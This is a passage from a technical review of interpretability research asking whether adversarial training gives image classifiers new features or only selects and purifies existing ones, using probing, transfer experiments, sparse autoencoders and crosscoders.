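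Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on language models, using the input layer as the baseline. For part-of-speech labels in ELMo, the usual difference in scores was 0.20 bits at the first contextual layer and 0.16 at the second, while the conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the input layer already held.

To measure the gain under attack, the researcher can fit the combined readout on adversarial examples computed through both networks. The readout can give the standard activations no weight, so the standard network's fragility need not lower the combined readout's robust accuracy. The baseline is a readout of the standard network alone, also fitted adversarially. Balogh and Jelasity's stitching results suggest that this baseline would have little robust accuracy in the late layers, so the gain would be large.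 But it would also be large if the robust network had only purified copies of standard features. A gain on clean images is harder to explain by purification, because a purified feature and its original have nearly the same values on those images.

### How large the gain must be

Almost any second network improves a classifier somewhat, so the gain needs a control. The following figures are invented.

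| Input to the readout | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 95.0% | – |
| Standard network and a second standard network | 95.6% | 0.6 points |
| Standard network and a robust network | 95.8% | 0.8 points |

The robust network adds 0.8 points, but a second standard network adds 0.6, so only the other 0.2 points can be credited to adversarial training.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a difference of 0.2 points is 20 images. The choice of test images alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.2 points. If the two combinations had separate test sets, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, larger than the 0.2-point difference observed.

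Testing both combinations on the same images is more precise, because only the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly affect the comparison. With n such images, the standard error of the difference is about √n images. If the robust combination is right on 60 of them and the other is right on 40, the difference of 20 is two standard errors, just enough to be significant at the 5% level. If the split is 110 to 90, the difference is still 20, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.48 percentage points, which includes zero.

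That interval ignores variation between training runs. If the difference had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across sets of networks, the researcher would need at least seven independent sets to distinguish an average of 0.2 points from zero. A believable result should have a standard error of about 0.1 points or less that includes both sources of variation. Measuring the gain in bits may help, since cross-entropy changes whenever a prediction becomes more or less confident, while accuracy changes only when the predicted class does.

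Even a reliable 0.2 points would not show that adversarial training learns features that standard training does not, because networks trained in different ways tend to make different mistakes, which makes them more useful in combination. A standard network trained on images with random noise of the same size as the attacks would be a good extra control. A gain below 0.6 points would also be ambiguous, because the robust network could contribute a new feature and still help less overall than a more accurate standard network.

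### Combining the two kinds of network

Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, ran an experiment much like this one. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet with standard training and with adversarial training against a one-step attack. They joined pairs of the trained networks at the last layer and trained each pair three times on each of ten image datasets, for 30 epochs each time.

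Besides single networks and mixed pairs, they trained pairs of two standard networks and pairs of two robust ones, which are the necessary control. The mixed pairs beat either kind of single network on most datasets. Taken alone, that result would seem to show that robust features add something.

The result is less impressive when compared with the matched pairs. Pairs of standard networks tended to be the most accurate on the six datasets with larger images, including ImageNet, and pairs of robust networks on the four with small images, including CIFAR-10. The mixed pairs were about as accurate as the better matched pair on every dataset. So adding a robust network to a standard one had no clear advantage over adding a second standard network for larger images. It did seem to help for small images, but two robust networks were usually better still.

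Itazuri and colleagues infer that mixed pairs can use patterns at various scales, which seems reasonable. Their experiment is weaker evidence about whether the robust representation adds new content. They report the comparison as learning curves, without the numbers needed to judge a difference of a few tenths of a point. They also describe the networks as pre-trained and do not mention freezing them, so the additional training may have changed the features.

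### Transfer to other datasets

If a robust network has useful features that a standard one lacks, those features might help with new tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained both kinds of network on ImageNet and applied them to twelve other image classification datasets. In one version they froze the network and trained only a linear readout of its last layer before the output. In the other they fine-tuned the whole network. The table shows accuracies averaged over ten runs for five of the datasets.

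| Dataset | Frozen, robust | Frozen, standard | Fine-tuned, robust | Fine-tuned, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 81.29% | 98.70% | 97.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% | 89.22% | 86.20% |
| Cars | 51.35% | 44.54% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Food | 69.32% | 65.73% | 89.10% | 88.61% |
| Flowers | 92.05% | 91.83% | 96.94% | 97.13% |

With frozen features, the robust networks had higher average accuracy on all twelve datasets. The gain averaged about 5 points, though it was negligible on a few datasets. This is surprising because the robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues report that a concurrent study by Utrera and colleagues reached similar conclusions. Salman's group also found that robust networks were better starting points for detecting and outlining objects.

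After fine-tuning, the robust networks' average advantage fell to less than 1 point. The standard networks nearly caught up, but fine-tuning can create new features as well as uncover existing ones. The results with frozen networks are more relevant to what a robust representation adds, though they depend on how easily a readout can use the features.

Suppose both networks have the feature a new task needs, with a variance of 1 in the robust network and 0.0001 in the standard one. If the readout minimises squared error plus a penalty of 0.01 times the squared weight, it keeps a fraction v/(v + 0.01) of the feature's effect, where v is the variance. This is 99% for the robust network and 1% for the standard one. With no penalty and unlimited data, both readouts would use the feature fully. The standard network in Li and Li's theory gives the robust feature a tiny weight, so it could transfer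 badly when the readout is penalised.

Readout difficulty is a less convincing explanation for CIFAR-10, where the gap was still 14 points even though the readout had 50,000 training images. Some useful features were probably hard to read from the standard network's last layer, but an earlier layer might still have contained them in an accessible form. The CIFAR images were also an awkward test for the standard network, because Salman and colleagues enlarged them from 32 × 32 pixels to the size of ImageNet images, which left them without fine detail.

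To test the effect of image resolution, they shrank the images in all twelve datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Transfer accuracy on every dataset then varied with the perturbation limit used in training almost as it had on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the original images, the best ℓ2 limits had been 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and roughly a tenth as large for the rest, so on most of the datasets the robust networks that transferred best had trained against very weak attacks. The robust networks' large advantage on CIFAR seems to come mainly from features that still work on blurred images.

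As Salman and colleagues widened the networks, transfer accuracy kept rising for the robust ones but levelled off or fell for the standard ones. This hints that robust networks use the extra capacity to learn features that the standard ones lack. But they might equally use it to separate features that had overlapped, which would make the same content easier to read.

To test whether a robust network adds new information or makes existing information easier to read out, one could freeze all the features and compare a standard network paired with a robust one against two standard networks on each new dataset. One could also rescale every feature to unit variance and use more training images. If the robust network's advantage then disappeared, easier readout would be the likely explanation.

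### Larger patterns

The features a robust network adds, if any, seem to involve shapes and strong edges more than fine texture. Itazuri and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected standard and robust networks. Both responded to the main object, but the robust networks hardly responded to fine textures such as an insect's wing or a dog's coat.

They also altered ImageNet images and measured the networks' accuracy on them without retraining. A median filter, which removes weak edges and noise but keeps strong edges, lowered the standard networks' accuracy more than the robust networks', and after enough applications the robust networks were more accurate. Ordinary blurring, which weakens all edges, left the gap in accuracy roughly unchanged. On images with altered textures, the robust ResNet-50 was 11.08% accurate and the standard one 6.90%, although the standard one was more accurate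 on the original images (75.84% versus 71.52%).

A robust network could do better than a standard one on images with misleading textures without having learned any new features. If the standard network has features for both shape and texture, misleading textures can outweigh the shapes. A robust network with the same shape features but no texture features would avoid this problem. Itazuri and colleagues looked directly at the first-layer filters of a standard and a robust network and found broadly similar patterns. The robust network's filters had smaller values and sometimes showed a grid-like pattern that the standard network's lacked.

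Ignoring texture does not fully explain why adversarially trained networks transfer better, either. Salman and colleagues tested networks trained on images with altered textures, which also discourages reliance on texture. The adversarially trained networks transferred better on every dataset in the comparison.

### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, examined which classes each feature helps to identify. Cross-class features help with more than one class, as wheels do for cars and trucks, while class-specific features, such as a deer's antlers, help with only one.

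Their measure starts from the last layer. If g(x) holds the activations before the output, and W[i, j] is the weight that class i gives to feature j, then feature j contributes g(x)ⱼW[i, j] to the score for class i. Wei and colleagues compute these contributions for attacked test images of class i and average them to get a vector Aᵢ. They then compare the vectors of different classes:

$$C[i,j] = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2}, \qquad \mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max(C[i,j],\,0)$$

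Class attribution similarity (CAS) has 90 terms when there are ten classes, so the highest possible score is 90. That score would mean that every class relied on the same features in the same proportions.

They tracked the score while adversarially training a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Robust accuracy is in brackets.

| Stage of training | ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | ℓ∞ limit 12/255 | ℓ∞ limit 16/255 |
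|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Most robust checkpoint | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last epoch | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

At every limit, the network relied on shared features most when it was most robust, and much less afterward. Over the same period, it became less robust on test images but kept improving on attacked training images, which researchers call robust overfitting.

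Wei and colleagues suggest that a shared feature becomes a liability late in training. Wheels raise the score for "truck" even when the picture shows a car, so a network that is already nearly perfect on its training images can reduce its loss further by ignoring them. In their simplified model, each of three classes has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Features that are present have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Adversarial training drops the shared features when the perturbation limit exceeds

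$$\varepsilon_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

If μ is 1 and σ is 0.5, this threshold is about 0.36. But Wei and colleagues prove that for any limit below 0.5, increasing the weight of the shared features, up to that of the class-specific ones, makes the true class more likely to beat any given rival under attack. Training with a limit between 0.36 and 0.5 therefore discards features that would have helped.

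Softer labels, which give some probability to similar classes, reduce the pressure to drop features those classes share. When Wei and colleagues trained a network to match another network's predicted probabilities as well as the labels, CAS differed little between the most robust checkpoint and the final one.

They also report that standard networks score much lower than robust ones, which generally score above 20. If that held in a fair comparison, cross-class features would be good candidates for what adversarial training adds. But they measured standard networks on clean images and robust networks on attacked ones. An attack pushes an image's activations towards those of another class, which might itself make the classes look more alike. The choice of checkpoint also matters, since the robust network trained at 8/255 scores only 9.0 by the last epoch.

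CAS also depends on how much a network uses its features. If a network gave wheels no weight when scoring trucks, its CAS would fall even though the wheel feature was still among its activations. A standard network could therefore have the same cross-class features as a robust one and use them less. To find out, a researcher would measure CAS for both networks on clean and attacked images, then try to predict the robust network's shared features from the standard network's activations. The researcher would also need to test both the most robust checkpoint and the last one, because a feature that helps at epoch 108, where robustness peaked in one reported run at 8/255, may contribute little by epoch 200.

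## Counting and matching features with sparse autoencoders

Linear readouts can miss features that a network has, for example because of superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions and their directions overlap. Suppose a standard network encodes 100 independent features of equal variance in 20 dimensions, spread evenly. The best linear readouts then have an R² of only about 0.2 per feature, because the 100 R² values can add up to at most 20. Now suppose adversarial training drops 80 of the features and gives each of the other 20 its own dimension. A researcher who predicts those 20 linearly from the standard network would find an additionality of about 0.8 and wrongly conclude that adversarial training had added them, when it had only selected them.

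Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this error by using the fact that most features are absent from most images. Researchers have used them to count the features in standard and robust networks. A crosscoder, which is a version for two networks, can match features between the two.

### How a sparse autoencoder lists features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations h as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry i has a direction dᵢ and, for each image, an activity zᵢ:

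$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second, called an ℓ1 penalty, keeps most activities at zero. Another design, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activities. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons. To find out what an entry represents, researchers look at the images on which it is most active.

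A dictionary entry is only a candidate feature, since a larger dictionary may split one feature into several entries. Bereska and colleagues tested this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, using a simple task that limits how many meaningful features a network can have. With a weak sparsity penalty, the measured number of features kept growing with the dictionary. With a moderate penalty it levelled off, and with a very strong one the features disappeared.

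### How overlap could make a network fragile

Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length one, and aᵢ its strength in an image. If the network reads feature j by projecting the activations onto vⱼ, it gets

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few of them are active at once, but an attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

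With 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the directions of two features typically overlap by about 0.2. Without overlap, an attack that changes the feature strengths by a total length of ε can move one readout by at most ε. With this much overlap, it can move the readout by up to √5 × ε, or about 2.2ε, where 5 is the number of features per dimension. That effect alone is too small to explain why standard networks fail completely under attack, but Gorton and Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that it compounds because the attacker can exploit the overlap again at every layer.

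Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability with small models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a model packs more features into the same space when each feature is active less often. They trained 30 models, varying how often features were active from always to 10% of the time, and attacked them with changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs.

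New models trained on equal parts clean and attacked inputs had less superposition and were less vulnerable than standard models at the same sparsity. In the pair examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the standard model.

Gorton and Lewis measured superposition by adding up the squared lengths of the feature directions, so 100 features of length 0.7 count the same as 49 of length 1. The total could fall because every feature shrank, even if none were dropped, so this measure doesn't show whether the adversarially trained models dropped features.

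### Evidence from a real network

Researchers cannot measure superposition directly in a real network, because they do not know its true features. Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a substitute. They fitted TopK autoencoders, which kept only the 8, 16 or 32 largest entries, to ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues had trained with adversarial perturbations limited to ℓ2 norms of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition, and say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

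Reconstruction error can also differ between networks for reasons other than superposition. Two networks might each give every feature its own neuron, and so have no superposition, but if a typical image activates 8 features in one and 100 in the other, an autoencoder limited to 8 entries will reconstruct the first well and the second badly. Error can also fall because a few directions carry most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports autoencoders for language models that explained 99.96% of the variance in a layer but missed 33% of the variance outside its strongest direction. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations before fitting, but this does not remove correlations between neurons, so a few directions could still carry most of the variance.

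It is also unclear which network they studied. They call it a ResNet-18, but the layer widths they give, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50.

In a further experiment, PGD attacks raised the average number of active autoencoder entries in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while one-step attacks raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that attacks exploit interference. But an autoencoder fitted to ordinary images may use more entries for any unusual input, so the comparison needs images with random noise as a control.

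### Controlling the overlap directly

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) avoids autoencoders by studying a classifier's last layer, where the weight vector for each class is known. If the layer below has fewer dimensions than there are classes, these vectors must overlap.

Their synthetic task gives the network some evidence for each of k classes and asks which class has the most. The network squeezes the evidence through m dimensions before answering. Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best ℓ2 attack for raising the score of class t relative to class s is

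$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

where W_e maps the input to the m dimensions and w_t and w_s are the class vectors. The attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to how far their vectors overlap with w_t − w_s. PGD attacks closely matched this prediction, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97.

When m equalled k, all 1,000 attacks failed. Raising the number of classes from 2 to 8 with m fixed at 2 lowered robust accuracy from 98.7% to 11.1%, and raising the number of classes from 5 to 20 with m fixed at 5 lowered it from 92.0% to 33.5%. Some of the decline could come from the task itself, since the gap between the highest-scoring class and the next is smaller when there are more classes.

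Both the amount of overlap between the vectors and their arrangement mattered. When the inputs were independent, each model arranged its classes differently, and attacks transferred between separately trained models only 5% of the time. When correlations in the inputs gave every model nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. This may help explain why Gorton and Lewis found robust models that were less vulnerable than expected from their amount of superposition.

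Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer to vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table shows how well overlaps between class vectors predicted an attack's effect on classes other than its source and target.

| Width of the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy attacked at 2/255 | Correlation with overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
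| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

Overlap clearly shapes the attacks. But widening the layer until each class could have its own dimension raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 points, while clean accuracy rose by 31.5. Most of the vulnerability must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from overlap in earlier layers or from something other than overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They leave the effects of adversarial training to future work.

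### Do robust models drop only the fragile features?

If superposition makes a network fragile, adversarial training might reduce superposition by dropping features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Adam Elimadi asks which features adversarial training drops, using the same kind of model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. He made 30 features robust by multiplying their values by 6.0 and the other 70 non-robust by multiplying theirs by 0.2. He trained models at four sparsity levels, where a sparsity of 0.9 means each feature is absent 90% of the time. At every level, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The standard model dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

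The experiment's design almost guarantees this result, so it is weaker support for selection than it appears. The attack limit is 10% of the average input's length. At a sparsity of 0.9, about three robust features are active in each input, with values between 5.4 and 6.0, so the average length is a little over 9 and the attack limit is about 0.9. About seven non-robust features are also active, each with a value of at most 0.2, and their combined length is about 0.5. The attacker can erase all of these non-robust features together, or switch on about 20 that should be off, but cannot remove even one robust feature.

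Dropping the non-robust features also adds very little to the model's loss, which is the squared reconstruction error, because all 70 together contribute only about 0.3% of the squared signal. It would therefore be surprising if adversarial training kept them.

In Elimadi's first experiment, all 100 features had the same distribution, so none was less robust than any other by design. The adversarially trained models still dropped more features than the standard ones, which is harder to explain by selection of robust features. He attributes the difference to distinct classes of features, but these data contained no such classes. A limited capacity for encoding features robustly may be enough to make a model drop some. He chose the four sparsity levels because the adversarially trained model consistently dropped more features in that range. At sparsities of 0.98 and above, both kinds of model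 kept all the features.

Adversarial training adds a feature if the adversarially trained model keeps one that the standard model drops. That could not happen at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90, where the standard model kept all 100 features. At 0.78 and 0.80, Elimadi reports how many features the standard model dropped but not which ones. If any of them were robust, adversarial training retained features that standard training lost. It seems unlikely that the standard model dropped robust features, because a robust feature matters about 900 times as much to the loss as a non-robust one.

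A more informative experiment would give the features a range of strengths, some just above the attack limit and some just below it. It would also include robust features that standard training tends to neglect, as in Li and Li's data, so that both selection and addition would be possible.

### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues counted features in trained image classifiers. Simply counting the active entries of a sparse autoencoder would give a rare, faint entry as much weight as a common, strong one. They instead compute each entry's share pᵢ of the total activity across all images, and define the number of effective features as

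$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If four entries each have a quarter of the activity, F is 4. If their shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, and values above 1 mean that features must overlap. In toy models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

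They then trained networks with standard and adversarial training and compared the counts. The small networks classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and the ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10.

| Network and task | Effect of adversarial training on the number of effective features |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Small networks, three classes | More with weak attacks, then fewer with strong ones |
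| Small networks, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer, especially in early layers |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, middle layers | Little change |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Up to four times as many |

Network capacity also mattered. Networks with one hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even when the task had ten classes. When Bereska and colleagues cut the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the late layers no longer gained features. They conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when it does not. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

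The growth of F in the late layers of the ResNet-18 is consistent with adversarial training adding features there, but F can also rise without any new feature. If a network has four features with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and adversarial training makes the shares equal, F rises from 2.6 to 4. Selection alone can raise F in this way, because it changes how much a network uses each feature.

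F can also stay the same when the features change. If a robust network lost 50 of 100 equally active features and gained 50 equally active new ones, F would still be 100. An increase from 100 to 200 would not show whether the original 100 were still there. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish a network that elaborates its old features from one that replaces them.

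The counts also depend on which images are used. To estimate how the counts vary with task and capacity, they pooled counts from clean and attacked images. Gorton and Lewis found that attacks can raise the number of active entries even when the network is unchanged, so using only clean images would give a fairer comparison between standard and robust networks.

### Matching features with a crosscoder

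To find out whether two networks have the same features, Bereska and colleagues propose training a crosscoder on a standard network and a robust one. A crosscoder describes both networks with a single list of activities but gives each entry a separate direction in each network. The procedure would be as follows:

1. The researcher runs the same images through both networks and records the activations h^S and h^R at a chosen layer of each, scaled so that both have the same total variance.
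2. An encoder turns the two sets of activations into one sparse list of activities fᵢ.
3. Two decoders reconstruct the activations from that list, using direction dᵢ^S for the standard network and dᵢ^R for the robust one.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and both decoders to minimise

$$\|h^S - \hat h^S\|_2^2 + \|h^R - \hat h^R\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^S\|_2 + \|d_i^R\|_2\right)$$

5. The researcher labels each entry by the relative length of its two directions:

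$$\rho_i = \frac{\|d_i^R\|_2}{\|d_i^S\|_2 + \|d_i^R\|_2}$$

A ratio near 0.5 means both networks use the entry. A ratio near 1 means only the robust network uses it, and a ratio near 0 means only the standard network does. Addition predicts many useful entries with ratios near 1, while selection predicts many near 0 and almost none near 1.

The method can also be used on networks with different architectures. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary on three vision models that had learned from different tasks, none with adversarial training. At each step, they encoded the activations of one randomly chosen model and used the result to reconstruct the activations of all three. They found features common to all the models, from colours and curves to whole objects, and some specific to one model.

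Their encoding method is useful for testing whether adversarial training learns features that standard training does not. An ordinary crosscoder computes each activity from both networks together, so a "shared" entry might depend mostly on information from the robust network. If the researcher instead computes the activities from the standard network alone, then uses them to reconstruct the robust network's activations, the reconstruction can use only information from the standard network.

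### When shared features look exclusive

The ℓ1 penalty can make a shared feature seem to belong to only one network. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) cites Minder and colleagues (2025) on two such errors, shrinkage and latent decoupling.

The penalty in the loss function can cause shrinkage. Suppose that an active feature has a strength of 1 in the robust network and 0.1 in the standard one, and that λ is 0.2. For an isolated feature, the penalty lowers each fitted strength by λ/2, or to zero if the strength is smaller than that. The fitted strengths are therefore 0.9 and 0, and the ratio is 1. The crosscoder labels the feature exclusive to the robust network, even though the standard network has a weak version of it.

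This is a serious problem for testing whether adversarial training adds features. In Li and Li's theory, the robust feature that standard training neglects is weak in this way, so a crosscoder with an ℓ1 penalty could classify it as new even though a linear readout would recover it easily.

Decoupling means that the crosscoder represents one shared feature by separate entries, one for each network. The penalty does not prevent this. If the feature has a strength of 1 in both networks, the penalty is λ(1 + 1) for one shared entry and λ + λ for two exclusive entries, which is the same.

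Many recent crosscoders use BatchTopK instead, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of inputs. A shared entry takes up one of these places where two exclusive entries would take up two, so training favors merging the exclusive entries into a shared one.

### When exclusive features look shared

BatchTopK can cause the opposite error. The usual version keeps the entries with the highest scores, where an entry's score is its activity multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. A feature present in only one network therefore needs to be twice as strong as a feature present in both to score the same. Rare features are at a further disadvantage because they do little to reduce the average reconstruction error.

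Kassem and colleagues found this problem when they compared language models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic. The crosscoder used its dictionary entries for shared features and missed the small changes responsible for the new behaviour. To fix this, they reserved 80% of the dictionary for entries that are not shared, and added a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. That term suits comparisons between a fine-tuned network and its original, such as the robust CLIP encoder of Schlarmann and colleagues and the original CLIP encoder. It would not suit two separately trained networks, where subtracting activations makes little sense because the same neuron can represent different things in each.

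In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a separately trained mixture of experts, which sends each input through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder labelled many entries as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share.

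They may be right, but the cosine is poor evidence unless one network started from the other's weights, because separately trained networks can represent the same feature in unrelated directions. A better test is to compute an entry's activity from each network alone and check whether the two values agree across images.

Their improved crosscoder forces some of the shared entries to have the same direction in both models, which is the only reason those entries have a cosine near 1. It labelled 18,940 entries as shared, 3,226 as exclusive to the ordinary model and 910 as exclusive to the mixture of experts. The ratios did not fall into three clear groups, so these numbers depend on the chosen cut-offs. At those cut-offs, an entry can count as exclusive to one model even if its direction in the other is 60% as long. Requiring ρ to be above 0.9 would be stricter, since the standard direction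 would then have to be less than a ninth as long as the robust one.

Purified features can also look shared. The robust feature r and its fragile counterpart s have a correlation of 0.98 on clean images, so a single entry can explain 99% of their combined variance. Adding a second entry would barely reduce a crosscoder's reconstruction error on clean images, even though the remaining 1% separates the two features under attack. Training on both clean and attacked images would increase the error from using a single entry, making the crosscoder much more likely to separate the features.

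### What a study of image classifiers would need

A convincing study would begin with pairs of networks whose true difference is known. The researcher could add a fixed vector to the robust network's activations on only 2% of the images. The crosscoder should label this artificial feature exclusive to the robust network. A second version would also add the feature to the standard network at a tenth of the strength, to test for shrinkage. Repeating both versions with stronger, weaker, rarer and more common features would show which differences the crosscoder can detect and how often it mislabels them. Kassem and colleagues did something similar with ten language models that other researchers had trained to have particular beliefs or habits.

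The labels should also stay the same when the autoencoder is retrained. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on the same language models from different starting points and looked for matching entries. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important entries had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen entries. They traced the problem to a single direction that carried nearly all the variance. Each autoencoder had built that direction from different entries.

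Adding an ℓ1 penalty to their TopK autoencoders largely fixed this, raising the share of the top 50 entries with a match from 6.4% to 94.9% in GPT-2. But in a crosscoder, the same penalty can make shared features look exclusive. Delisle and Tan's other solution, which removes the strongest direction before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards, may therefore be safer. It raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Image classifiers may not have such a dominant direction, so the researcher should check for one first.

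The second-seed control needs a separate crosscoder with the same dictionary size and sparsity as the first, trained on two standard networks. Both crosscoders should reconstruct their networks' activations about equally well, since features in the part that a crosscoder fails to reconstruct get no label.

Each entry that still looks exclusive to the robust network needs two more tests. One checks whether the robust network uses the entry. The researcher can subtract the entry's contribution from the activations, measure the change in clean and robust accuracy, and compare it with the change from removing other entries of similar strength.

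The other question is whether the standard network lacks the feature. To test this, the researcher can fit a sparse autoencoder to the standard network alone and use its feature activities to predict the crosscoder entry's activity, computed from the robust network alone, on clean images and under fresh attacks. If the prediction works in both cases, that would mean the standard network already had the feature in superposition, however the crosscoder labeled it. If it works only on clean images, that would suggest purification.
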